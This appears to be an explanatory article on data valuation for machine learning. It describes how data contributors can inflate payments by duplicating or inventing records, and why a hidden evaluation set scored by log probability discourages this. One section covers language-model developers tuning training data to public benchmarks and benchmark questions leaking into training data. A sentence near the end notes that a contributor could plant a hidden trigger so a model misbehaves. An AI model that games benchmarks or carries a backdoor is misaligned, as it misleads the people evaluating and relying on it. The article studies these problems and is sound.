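# Hiding the evaluation set from data contributors to prevent gaming of data valuations

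## Data valuation and the incentive to game it

Data valuation assigns a number to a dataset according to how much it is worth for training a statistical model. Sometimes a model's owner wants to find the training examples that help or mislead the model, and then only the ranking of the numbers matters. In other cases, several owners have pooled their data, and the number, usually after some rescaling, determines how much money each owner receives. The 2022 survey *Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, by Sim, Xu and Low, breaks such valuations into common ingredients: the owners' datasets, a learning algorithm that turns data into a model, and a performance metric that scores the model or the data directly. A further formula then turns the scores into one value per owner.

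Suppose a few hospitals want a model that predicts heart disease, but none has enough patients, or varied enough patients, to train a good one alone. They send records to a trusted party, which trains a joint model and pays each hospital according to the value of the data it sent. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of arrangement. Each hospital is a *contributor* and the trusted party is the *evaluator*. The evaluator may hold some patient records of its own, which it uses only to score submissions, not for training. These records are the *evaluation set*, which most papers call the validation set or test set. The *valuation rule* is the published formula that turns a submitted dataset, together with any evaluation data, into a number.

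A contributor can submit something other than its *true dataset*, which is the dataset that captures everything the contributor knows about the task beyond what the evaluator knows. For example, a hospital that has corrected typing errors in its records, or added shifted copies of its scans because a shifted scan shows the same disease, may well have a true dataset that differs from its raw files.

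### From scores to payments

The simplest rule pays each hospital for the score of a model trained on its data alone, which ignores overlap between hospitals' data. Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model trained on the pooled data of a group $S$ of hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B hold the same records, and hospital C holds different ones. Alone, A and B each score 12 and C scores 9. A and B together still score 12, since the second copy adds nothing. Adding C to either or both of them raises the score to 18.

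What hospital A adds therefore depends on who is already there: 12 to an empty pool, 0 to a pool with B in it, 9 to a pool with only C. A *semivalue* is a weighted average of these added amounts over every group the contributor could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|C|}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all contributors. The weights are non-negative, depend only on the size of the group, and add up to 1 over all the groups. The *Shapley value*, from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the semivalue that gives every group size the same total weight. With three contributors there are three possible sizes (nobody, one other, two others), so each size gets 1/3. Two different groups have size one, and they split their third into 1/6 each. Hospital A's Shapley value is

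$$\tfrac13(12) + \tfrac16(0) + \tfrac16(9) + \tfrac13(0) = 5.5$$

and hospital C's is $\tfrac13(9) + \tfrac16(6) + \tfrac16(6) + \tfrac13(6) = 7$. Other weights give other answers. The Banzhaf value weights every group equally, whatever its size, and leave-one-out valuation counts only what a contributor adds to the full pool of the others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data alone | 12 | 12 | 9 | 33 |
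| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.75 | 17.25 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 18 |

Only the Shapley row adds up to 18, the score of the whole pool, which is convenient when that score represents revenue to be shared. The Shapley value also meets a set of fairness conditions that researchers in this field usually want. Leave-one-out does badly here because A and B each get nothing, since removing either one leaves the other in the pool.

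Under any of the last three rules, hospital A's payment depends on what the others submit. If B had submitted nothing, A's Shapley value would have been 10.5. So a hospital that wants to maximise its payment has to consider the other submissions as well as the evaluation set.

### The order of moves

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, treat valuation as a game between one contributor and an evaluator. It runs in this order:

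1. The evaluator publishes the valuation rule.
2. The evaluator draws the evaluation set.
3. The contributor sees its own data.
4. The contributor chooses what to submit, which may or may not be what it saw.
5. The evaluator computes the score and pays it.

The evaluator publishes the valuation rule at the start and withholds only the data that go into it. The rule is public because the evaluator wants to convince contributors that honesty is their best strategy, and they are unlikely to be convinced about a formula they do not know. Sim and colleagues also assume that all contributors agree on the statistical model behind the rule, or trust the evaluator to choose it, and that each contributor submits one dataset under one identity. An evaluator could enforce this last condition by asking for a business registration number.

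### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, argued that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...", wording he used again in Goodhart (2006). The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

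Accuracy on the evaluation set is the share of held-out patients that a model classifies correctly. Among datasets that hospitals collected for their own purposes, those that produce higher accuracy are mostly more useful, but nobody chose those datasets with accuracy in mind. Once accuracy sets the payment, a hospital has a reason to submit whichever of its possible datasets produces the highest accuracy. We can't assume that higher accuracy still indicates a more useful dataset when datasets are picked this way.

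The effect can occur even when no money is involved. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Mizrahi and colleagues selected pretraining data to match a particular group of benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks rose, but performance on other tasks got significantly worse.

Editing data is not in itself gaming. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues distinguishes the two by whether the edit adds information about the model's parameters. Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameters, $D$ the original data and $D'$ the edited data. The edit counts as strategic if $\theta \to D \to D'$ is a Markov chain, meaning that $D'$ adds no information about $\theta$ beyond what is already in $D$. By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, the best model built from $D'$ then has an expected loss at least as high as the best model built from $D$.

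When a hospital deletes records because a second doctor found the diagnoses to be wrong, it is using new information, and the deletion may improve the data. A hospital might also delete its rural patients because the evaluation set has few of them. That could raise a test score too, but it uses no new information if where a patient lives doesn't help predict the diagnosis once the other features are known.

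### What a contributor expects

A contributor who cannot see the evaluation set still has beliefs about it, which Bayesian statistics describes with three distributions. The *prior* is what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing data. The *posterior* is what they believe after seeing data, calculated from the prior and the data using Bayes' rule. The *predictive distribution* is what they then expect unseen data to look like.

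The Gaussian example illustrates this. The unknown quantity is a mean $\mu$, such as the population average of some standardised blood measurement. Its prior is $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals $\mu$ plus noise of variance 1. The contributor has seen one observation, equal to 1.

The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between 0 and 1 and the variance halves, giving the posterior $N(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The predictive distribution for a new observation is $N(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$. Its mean is the same, but its variance is larger because it includes both the observation's noise and the remaining uncertainty about $\mu$.

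### Truthful rules

Let $U(d', T)$ be the value of submitting dataset $d'$ when the evaluation set is $T$. A rule is *truthful* if, for every true dataset $d$ and every alternative $d'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(d', T) \mid D = d\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[U(d, T) \mid D = d\big]$$

The expectation is taken over the contributor's predictive distribution for $T$, given the data it actually holds. The truthfulness guarantee therefore holds only on average, and on a particular draw of the evaluation set, a contributor who lied may well do better than it would have by being honest. Contributors do not have to calculate the expectation themselves, but they do have to believe that the inequality holds.

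$T$ can stand for something other than a held-out set. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) uses no evaluation set and takes the expectation over the other contributors' datasets, assuming those contributors are honest. Truthfulness is then an equilibrium property, meaning that honesty is a contributor's best response when the others are honest. With Shapley values and a held-out set, a contributor knows neither the evaluation data nor the other submissions, so the expectation is over both.

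An evaluator can satisfy this definition by paying every contributor a fixed amount, such as 100 dollars or nothing, whatever data it sends, because the inequality then holds with equality everywhere. Such rules give contributors no reason either to lie or to be honest, and they do not distinguish good data from bad. The useful property is *strict* truthfulness, which requires the inequality to be strict whenever $d'$ would lead to a different posterior from $d$. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues defines a closely related condition called sensitivity, and a graded version in which the expected loss from misreporting is at least a constant $\alpha$ times the distance between the false posterior and the true one.

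Strictness doesn't cover changes to the data that leave the posterior unchanged. In the Gaussian example, the posterior depends only on the number of values and their sum, so a contributor who saw 0 and 2 could submit 1 and 1 and the posterior would still be $N(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Chen and colleagues show that if the datasets are independent given the parameters, and each submission yields the right posterior by itself, then the pooled submissions do too. An evaluator who only wants to learn $\mu$ therefore loses nothing, but one who later wants to use the individual records for something else might.

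The word "everything" in the definition of the true dataset matters too. Suppose a hospital knows that its measurements run a fixed amount below those in the evaluation set, but it submits only the measurements, and the evaluator does not know the size of the offset. For a Gaussian model of this situation, Chen and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that the only truthful rules are those whose expected payment depends on the number of submitted values and not on their average. Two hospitals with different readings and different offsets can hold identical beliefs about the evaluation set, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart.

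### What a contributor may know

Whether a rule is truthful depends on what the contributor knows when it submits, because that knowledge determines the distribution in the inequality. The contributor always knows the rule. If the only other thing it knows is its own value of 1, it expects an evaluation point to follow $N(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$, as above.

A contributor may also know something about the distribution behind the evaluation data, and even a summary of it can be enough to act on. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which everyone knows that half of the evaluation records are positive, while 90% of the contributor's own records are positive. If the evaluator scores a certain kind of classifier by its test error, the contributor can, with high probability, improve its expected score by removing one well-chosen positive record.

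In the extreme case, the contributor knows $\mu$ itself, so it expects evaluation points to follow $N(\mu, 1)$ whatever its own data are. Contributors with different datasets $d$ and $d'$ then hold the same belief about $T$. Under a truthful rule, the first must expect $d$ to score at least as well as $d'$, and the second must expect the reverse. Because they share the same belief, the two expected scores must be equal. A truthful rule therefore gives every dataset the same expected score, which makes it useless for valuing data.

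The contributor may have seen some evaluation points, through a leak or because the evaluator released a sample. If it has seen one point, with value 2, it is certain about that point and its belief about the others shifts to $N(1, \tfrac43)$. An evaluator who released a sample can allow for this by computing the score as if the sample were already common knowledge. Chen and colleagues show that their own score stays truthful with this adjustment, which requires the evaluator to know which points have been disclosed.

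A contributor can use knowledge of the others' data in a similar way, because their records also carry information about $\mu$. Under Shapley values, this knowledge also lets hospital A find out that B holds the same records. When the evaluator scores each contributor against the others' submissions, a contributor who sees those submissions has in effect seen the evaluation set.

Finally, the contributor may know every evaluation point and everything else that enters the formula. It can then compute its exact payment, rather than an expected one, for any dataset it might send, and choose the one that pays the most.

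## Valuations with nothing hidden

Some valuation rules need no evaluation set. The evaluator applies a published formula to the submitted data alone, so a contributor can work out its exact payment before it sends anything. Researchers designed such rules because contributors often can't agree on an evaluation set. For example, a children's hospital and a hospital with mostly elderly patients want the model to do well on different people. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) calls reaching agreement "tedious or even impossible".

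In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Sim and colleagues show how a contributor can inflate their valuation under four of these rules. The rules are reasonable when contributors are honest, since larger and more varied datasets tend to produce better models.

### Number of records and volume

The simplest rule pays for the number of records, $v(D) = |D|$. A hospital with 500 records can submit each one twice and be paid for 1,000. An evaluator can delete exact duplicates before counting, but the hospital can get around this by changing a digit in each copy.

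In 2021, Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, proposed paying for variety instead. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per record and one column for each of $f$ features. The value is the *volume*

$$v(D) = \sqrt{\det(X^\top X)}$$

which is large when the records differ from each other in many directions. For linear regression with a single feature, Xu and colleagues prove that, of two datasets, the one with the larger volume gives the lower squared error on the two combined. With more features this is only a tendency. In their simulations with up to ten features, the larger volume went with the lower error in more than half of the trials, which is a low bar.

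Suppose a contributor has two patients and two features, with rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix and the volume is 1. If the contributor sends both rows twice, $X^\top X$ doubles, so its determinant becomes 4 and the volume 2. In general, with $f$ features, sending $k$ copies of the data multiplies $X^\top X$ by $k$, the determinant by $k^f$ and the volume by $k^{f/2}$. The appendix by Sim and colleagues gives the volume factor as $\sqrt{k}$, which is correct only when $f = 1$ and understates the problem when there are more features. With ten features, sending everything twice multiplies the volume by 32 rather than $\sqrt{2}$.

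A contributor can also choose which records to copy. Xu and colleagues show that $m$ extra copies of one row $x$ multiply the volume by $\sqrt{1 + m\,x(X^\top X)^{-1}x^\top}$. The factor multiplying $m$ is largest for records unlike the rest, so a contributor gains most by copying the records of unusual patients.

Xu and colleagues knew about copying, and much of their paper describes a repair. The evaluator divides the feature space into small cubes, replaces all the records in each cube with their average, and computes the volume of the averages. It then adds a limited bonus for the number of records in each cube. The evaluator can set this bonus so that no amount of exact copying raises the value by more than about 10%. The repair also limits the gain from slightly altered copies if they fall in the same cube, but it doesn't limit the gain from invented patients. If the contributor above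 makes up a patient $(3,0)$, the volume rises from 1 to 3.16, and the repaired volume rises about as much because the new patient is alone in its cube.

### Information gain

*Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* values a dataset by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the model. For a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of an unknown function, the formula is

$$v(D) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + K/\sigma^2\right)$$

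where $K$ is a matrix of similarities between each pair of inputs (the *kernel*) and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Set the noise variance to 1, and let the similarity of an input to itself be 1 as well. One record is then worth $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.347$ nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With two copies, every entry of $K$ is 1, the determinant is 3 and the value is 0.549. Three copies give 0.693.

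Two patients with nothing in common are also worth 0.693 together, so a hospital with one patient can match a hospital with two by submitting its patient's row three times. The formula treats every row as a fresh measurement with its own noise. Measuring the same patient again would reduce the uncertainty, because the errors partly cancel, but a pasted row repeats the old error. Each extra copy adds less value, since $k$ copies are worth $\tfrac12\log(1+k)$, but the total has no upper limit and copying a row takes almost no effort.

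Xu and colleagues tested this with hotel reviews. They split the reviews at random between three contributors, replicated one contributor's data twice and another's ten times, and computed Shapley values. The share of the contributor whose data was replicated ten times rose noticeably under volume and information gain. It held steady under the repaired volume, and also when the evaluator scored models by their loss on held-out reviews.

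### Divergence from the prior

Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning*, value data by how far they move the evaluator's beliefs:

$$v(D) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. Averaged over all the datasets a contributor might turn out to have, this value equals the information gain. For any particular dataset it can be quite different, because it depends on what the contributor observed. In the Gaussian example, a submission of $n$ values with sum $s$ is worth

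$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{n+1} + \left(\frac{s}{n+1}\right)^2 - 1 + \log(n+1)\right]$$

The true dataset, the single value 1, is valued at 0.222. Submitting it twice raises the valuation to 0.438, and reporting 10 instead of 1 raises it to 12.6.

| Submission | Number of records | Volume | Information gain | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true dataset) | 1 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.222 |
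| 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.549 | 0.438 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 0.693 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.347 | 12.6 |

(Estimating a mean amounts to regression on a single feature that always equals 1, so volume grows here by the square root of the number of copies.)

The 2026 paper by Sim and colleagues gives a general proof for exponential families, the class of models whose posterior depends only on the number of records and a few sums over them. If a contributor multiplies its count and sums by a factor $\kappa$, the derivative of the value with respect to $\kappa$ is $\kappa$ times a variance, so the value never falls as $\kappa$ grows. Inflating these numbers is especially easy under the 2024 arrangement, where contributors protect privacy by sending only the count and sums, with random noise added, and never the records. A contributor can exaggerate by multiplying a few numbers, without making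 up any patients. The 2024 paper by Sim and colleagues states that the evaluator neither verifies the submissions nor gives contributors a reason to be truthful.

### Wrong labels at no cost

The last row of the table also shows that under the other three rules, a contributor who reports 10 instead of 1 receives exactly what an honest contributor would, because count, volume and information gain do not depend on the reported value. In the hospital case, volume and information gain use the patients' features but not their diagnoses, so a hospital could send real features with random diagnoses and lose nothing.

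A hospital might send wrong diagnoses because they protect its patients' privacy, and because they make the joint model worse for competitors, as Sim and colleagues point out. It would also save the expense of having a doctor check the labels. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for comparing valuation methods, reports that ignoring labels is often the main reason volume does poorly in practical tasks. Xu and colleagues see ignoring them as an advantage when labels are noisy, because the noise can't distort the valuation. They also show that someone who chooses the labels adversarially can make the dataset with the larger volume produce the worse model. The advantage is therefore small when contributors choose what to send, since it depends on the labels being wrong by accident.

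A better formula can't fix this as long as a contributor can send whatever it likes. The earlier argument about a contributor who knows $\mu$ also applies here, so when nothing is hidden, a truthful rule has to give every dataset the same value.

The argument fails if the evaluator can verify that each record is genuine. A contributor can then only withhold records, which never raises the count, the volume or the information gain. Withholding can still raise the divergence from the prior. In the Gaussian example, a contributor who saw 0 and 2 gets 0.438 for submitting both values and 0.597 for submitting only the 2. In a 2024 paper, Sim and colleagues suggest legal contracts and trusted data-sharing platforms to keep contributors honest, which relies on people enforcing the contracts rather than on the valuation formula.

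### An evaluation set the contributor can read

Suppose the evaluator pays for accuracy on an evaluation set that the contributor can read. The consequences are easy to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar patient in the training data and copying that patient's diagnosis.

A contributor can submit the evaluation set itself. Each evaluation patient's nearest neighbour is then a copy of their own record, at distance zero, so accuracy is 100% (unless two patients have identical features and different diagnoses). The evaluator learns nothing about new patients, because it already had these records.

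A dataset can get a perfect score and still be useless for diagnosing new patients. If the features have no connection with the disease and half of the patients are ill, honest datasets score about 50%. The copied dataset still scores 100%, although a model trained on it diagnoses new patients no better than a coin flip. Shapley values don't help much, because adding the copied dataset to any group of honest hospitals also raises the group's score to 100%.

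An evaluator can catch this by comparing submissions with its own records, so a more careful contributor would instead edit its own data to resemble the evaluation records.

### Edits that add no information

In the 2025 version of *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested whether such edits raise a dataset's valuation. They call an edit strategic if it adds no information about the model's parameters $\theta$. By Blackwell's theorem, such an edit can't improve the best model one can get from the data. This is because anyone who holds the original dataset $D$ can make the edit themselves, drawing random numbers if the edit requires them, so they can do anything with $D$ that they could do with the edited version $D'$.

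Under this definition, inventing records at random is strategic, and so is deleting records based only on the dataset itself. Harmless edits, such as reordering the rows, also count, because "strategic" refers to what an edit is based on, not to the contributor's motives.

Zheng and colleagues call a scoring rule strategy-proof if no strategic edit scores higher than leaving the data alone and the rule doesn't give everything the same score. The mutual information between a dataset and $\theta$ qualifies, because processing data can't increase the information it carries about $\theta$. Nobody can observe $\theta$, so Zheng and colleagues instead use the mutual information between the dataset and the test data, which they estimate by averaging PMI scores over many pairs of datasets.

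For the experiments they used two sets of small images. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits on blue or green backgrounds, and Corrupted CIFAR consists of photographs with altered brightness or contrast. The background and the type of alteration have no bearing on what the picture shows, but their proportions within each label differed between training and test data. The researchers then compared three edits:

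- *Denoising* removes records whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped.
- *Duplication* repeats some training images until the mix of backgrounds or alterations matches the test data.
- *Removal* deletes images until the mix matches.

Denoising uses new information, and the other two edits are strategic. The ranges below cover four regularisation strengths for the logistic regression, each averaged over 1,000 trials repeated ten times.

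| Edit | Images | Change in test accuracy (points) | Change in PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | MNIST | +0.14 to +0.91 | +6.5 to +13.6 |
| Duplication | MNIST | +1.43 to +3.84 | −1.8 to −2.8 |
| Removal | MNIST | +0.28 to +0.54 | −5.3 to −14.0 |
| Denoising | CIFAR | +7.24 to +7.37 | +1.3 to +1.8 |
| Duplication | CIFAR | +0.53 to +0.59 | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| Removal | CIFAR | +0.69 to +0.82 | −3.8 to −5.0 |

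Test accuracy rose after every edit, while the PMI score rose only after denoising. On the digits, a contributor paid by accuracy would have earned more by repeating images than by denoising the labels. On the photographs, denoising would still have earned far more, so the harm from paying by accuracy depends a good deal on the data. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with a more lopsided mix in the test set, removal raised accuracy by up to 2 points. To make any of these edits, a contributor needs to know only the proportions in the test data, not the individual images.

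Blackwell's theorem rules out any benefit from a strategic edit when each dataset is put to its best possible use. An ordinary logistic regression trained on a few hundred images falls short of that, which is why accuracy could still rise. The edited data do produce a model that is better at classifying pictures with the test set's mix of backgrounds, so the buyer benefits if its future pictures have the same mix. Zheng and colleagues treat the mix as an accident of the test set, in which case the buyer has paid for an improvement that won't carry over to its own pictures.

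Their score can fail when the datasets are too small to train a reasonable model, or so large that the sampled datasets overlap. The size of the estimated mutual information depends heavily on the choice of prior, although the ranking of datasets was fairly stable.

The score doesn't protect a visible evaluation set either. Its guarantee covers edits that add no information about $\theta$, but a contributor who has read the evaluation set can add some. In the Gaussian example, suppose the evaluation set is the single value 2. The contributor who saw 1 and reports 1 gets a PMI score of 0.39. If they can see the 2, they can instead report 4, a value nobody observed. This moves the centre of the evaluator's prediction to exactly 2 and raises the score to 1.14.

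### Matching training data to public benchmarks

Public benchmarks for language models are evaluation sets that anyone can read. Model developers are in roughly the same position as the contributor, because they choose training data knowing how others will score the result.

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi and colleagues ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 10% of the text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on pages resembling ten standard benchmarks averaged 66.5 on those benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for models trained on pages chosen by a strong general-purpose filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted models did worse, averaging 44.2 against 46.3. The loss was bigger when the target was narrower. In a smaller run, models trained on pages resembling HellaSwag, a test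 of choosing the right ending for a text, got 28.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained on pages resembling MMLU got 53.0%.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a similar but one-sided trade-off. Selecting text for a group of seven benchmarks raised scores on that group by 1.8 to 3.3 points over random selection, depending on the source of the text. Selecting for three other benchmarks lowered scores on the seven to about 1.7 points below random selection. Scores on those three barely depended on which group the researchers targeted.

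Choosing data to fit a task isn't suspect in itself. Blackwell's theorem assumes that using more data takes no resources, but a developer with trillions of words of web text may have only enough computing power to train on part of it, and so has to choose which part. In the 2025 experiment, targeted selection reached the same benchmark scores as existing filters with 35–55% of the computing power. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) helps explain such gains. It kept the pool of text, the model and the selection methods fixed and changed only the target. When the pool already resembled the target, selection brought no consistent lasting gain. When it didn't, two methods that used examples of the target raised the average score from 17.2 to 27.1 and 31.3, while methods that ignored the target did not bring such gains.

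Matching is legitimate when the benchmark represents work that the buyer wants done and the test questions stay out of the training data. A hospital that wants a model for reading chest X-rays has no reason to object if the developer looked for text about chest X-rays. Matching becomes gaming when the developer presents the score as evidence of something broader than the task it selected data for.

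Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Shadows* that narrow data also do lasting harm inside the model. They trained small language models either on a varied dataset or on one narrowed for the first half of training, by repeating text or rewriting it into more common forms. Statistics of the models' weights recovered after repetition but not fully after rewriting. The evidence is rather weak, because the narrowed data imitated only some effects of benchmark targeting and the final difference on one of the main measures was small (77.2% with the rewritten data and 78.6% with the varied data).

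*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to a benchmark without its test questions, from "benchleaking", where the questions themselves enter the training data. The researchers gave four publicly available models a benchmark question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some produced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark this way, including a typo from the original.

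When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, this model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions without having seen them. It also can't show whether anyone put the questions in the training data on purpose.

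Secret test questions would have prevented this kind of copying but would have done much less to prevent matching. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* normally selected web pages by their similarity to the benchmarks' published training questions, and as a check also tried the test questions. The average score was 62.3 with the training questions and 62.4 with the test questions.

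## A hidden evaluation set scored by predicted probability

Suppose the evaluator keeps its evaluation set secret and publishes everything else. A contributor will then send whichever dataset its beliefs about the evaluation data favour, so the evaluator needs a formula for which that dataset is the true one. Chen and colleagues use the PMI score, short for pointwise mutual information:

$$U(D,T) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T)$$

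The first term is the log probability that the agreed model gives to the evaluation set $T$ after learning from the submission $D$. The second is the log probability it gave to $T$ before anyone submitted data. The score is positive if the submission raised the probability of $T$, negative if it lowered it, and zero if nothing was submitted.

### Why honesty has the highest expected score

Let $d$ be the true dataset and $d'$ some other dataset the contributor might send. The contributor believes that the evaluation set follows $p(T \mid d)$, and this belief stays the same whatever it sends, because lying does not change what it has seen. If it sends $d$, it expects a score of

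$$\int p(t \mid d)\,\log p(t \mid d)\,dt \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log p(T)]$$

If it sends $d'$, the evaluator's model predicts with $p(t \mid d')$ instead, so the contributor expects

$$\int p(t \mid d)\,\log p(t \mid d')\,dt \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\log p(T)]$$

The last term is the same in both lines and cancels. The expected loss from lying is therefore

$$\int p(t \mid d)\,\log \frac{p(t \mid d)}{p(t \mid d')}\,dt = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(T \mid d)\,\|\,p(T \mid d')\big)$$

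which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the honest prediction and the false one. It is never negative. To see this, note that $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, so

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \int p(t \mid d)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid d')}{p(t \mid d)}\,dt \;\le\; \int p(t \mid d)\left(\frac{p(t \mid d')}{p(t \mid d)} - 1\right)dt \;\le\; 1 - 1 = 0$$

The two sides are equal only if the two predictions are identical. Sim and colleagues state that the score is strictly truthful, but this also requires that different posteriors give different predictions for the evaluation set. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the evaluation set is one toss. A contributor who saw one head and one tail predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does someone who saw no tosses, so the contributor could withhold both tosses without lowering their expected score.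 If the evaluation set has two tosses, the predicted probability of two heads is 3/10 with the data and 1/3 without it, so withholding the data lowers the expected score.

The proof holds even if the contributor knows the rule, the prior and the process that generates evaluation data from the parameters, and can compute $p(T \mid d)$ exactly. It requires only that the contributor not know which evaluation set was drawn, and that its true dataset contain all the information it has about the parameters. When a model predicts diagnoses from patients' features, the evaluator could even publish the evaluation patients' features and hide only their diagnoses. The same proof works with the features held fixed, provided that the features alone reveal nothing about the parameters. When the score was accuracy, by contrast, a contributor could raise it just by knowing the mix of patients in the evaluation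 set.

### The cost of duplicating a record

In the Gaussian example, the contributor has seen the single value 1. Let the evaluation set be one new observation. An honest submission leads the evaluator to predict $N(0.5, 1.5)$. If the contributor sends the value twice, the evaluator takes it for two independent observations and predicts $N(0.667, 1.333)$. For normal distributions with means $m, m'$ and variances $s, s'$, the divergence is

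$$\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{s'}{s} + \frac{s}{s'} + \frac{(m-m')^2}{s'} - 1\right]$$

which comes here to $\tfrac12(-0.118 + 1.125 + 0.021 - 1) = 0.014$ nats.

Duplication lowers the contributor's expected score because it makes the model too confident. The evaluator moves its estimate further from the prior mean of 0 and narrows its prediction, although the contributor knows that the copy added no evidence. The contributor therefore expects the evaluation point to fall, on average, below the centre of the new prediction, and to lie further from it than the model predicts. About three quarters of the drop in expected score comes from the shifted centre.

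The table compares the expected PMI score of several submissions with their payment under the previous section's divergence rule, which uses no evaluation data.

| Submission | Prediction for one point | Expected PMI score, one evaluation point | Expected PMI score, very many points | Divergence from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N(0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (the true dataset) | N(0.5, 1.5) | 0.081 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
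| 1, 1 | N(0.667, 1.333) | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.438 |
| 1, 1, 1 | N(0.75, 1.25) | 0.048 | −0.057 | 0.599 |
| 10 | N(5, 1.5) | −6.67 | −20.0 | 12.6 |

With very many evaluation points, an honest contributor's expected PMI score is 0.222, the same as its payment under the divergence rule. The hidden data change the result only for dishonest submissions. Sending the value twice nearly doubled the payment under that rule, but it lowers the expected PMI score by 40%.

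With one evaluation point, though, an average loss of 0.014 nats is very small compared with the honest score's standard deviation of 0.35 nats. Duplication scores higher than honesty on about 61% of draws. It gains up to 0.14 nats when the evaluation point falls between about 0.15 and 3.85, but it can lose much more outside that range. A contributor who compared the two strategies by trial and error would need several hundred payments to see that honesty pays more.

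The penalty for lying is small partly because a single noisy observation is weak evidence of which of two similar predictions was better. Ten evaluation points raise the penalty to 0.062 nats, and no number of points can raise it above 0.089. Small lies also carry small penalties in general, because the divergence grows with the square of the change. Reporting $1 + \varepsilon$ instead of 1 incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon^2/12$ nats, so the penalty for reporting 1.1 is less than 0.001. A contributor with an outside reason to alter its data slightly, such as protecting a patient's privacy, would hardly notice this. The evaluator can increase the penalty by multiplying all payments by a constant, but this also increases payments to honest contributors.

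### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* takes a probability forecast and the eventual outcome and returns a number. It is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower expected score. The proof above shows that the log score is strictly proper. Contributors choose a forecast indirectly, by choosing the data that the evaluator's model will use to make it.

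Secrecy alone is not enough, because a contributor can game a badly chosen scoring rule without knowing anything about which examples were drawn. Suppose a hospital's true dataset implies that a patient in the evaluation set has a 70% chance of being ill. The table shows the hospital's expected score if it sends data that make the model predict 51%, 70% or 99%.

| Scoring rule | 51% | 70% (honest) | 99% |
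|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability given to the outcome | 0.504 | 0.580 | 0.696 |
| Log score | −0.685 | −0.611 | −1.389 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.210 | 0.294 |

Paying for the probability that the model gave to the outcome, rather than for its logarithm, rewards exaggeration. The hospital is paid most if the model is certain, and it can easily make the model more certain by duplicating records.

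Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper in this example. The model predicts "ill" in all three cases, so the hospital expects to be right 70% of the time whichever data it sends. Sim and colleagues point out that a contributor paid for accuracy can therefore change the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave on certain inputs, as long as the most likely labels on the evaluation set stay the same.

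Accuracy can do worse than in this example, which assumes that the model trained on honest data predicts the label the hospital thinks most likely. In the earlier case where a contributor gained by deleting one well-chosen positive record, the evaluator trained a maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary midway between the closest records of the two classes. The contributor's surplus of positive records tends to push that boundary to the wrong place, and the contributor could correct this by lying.

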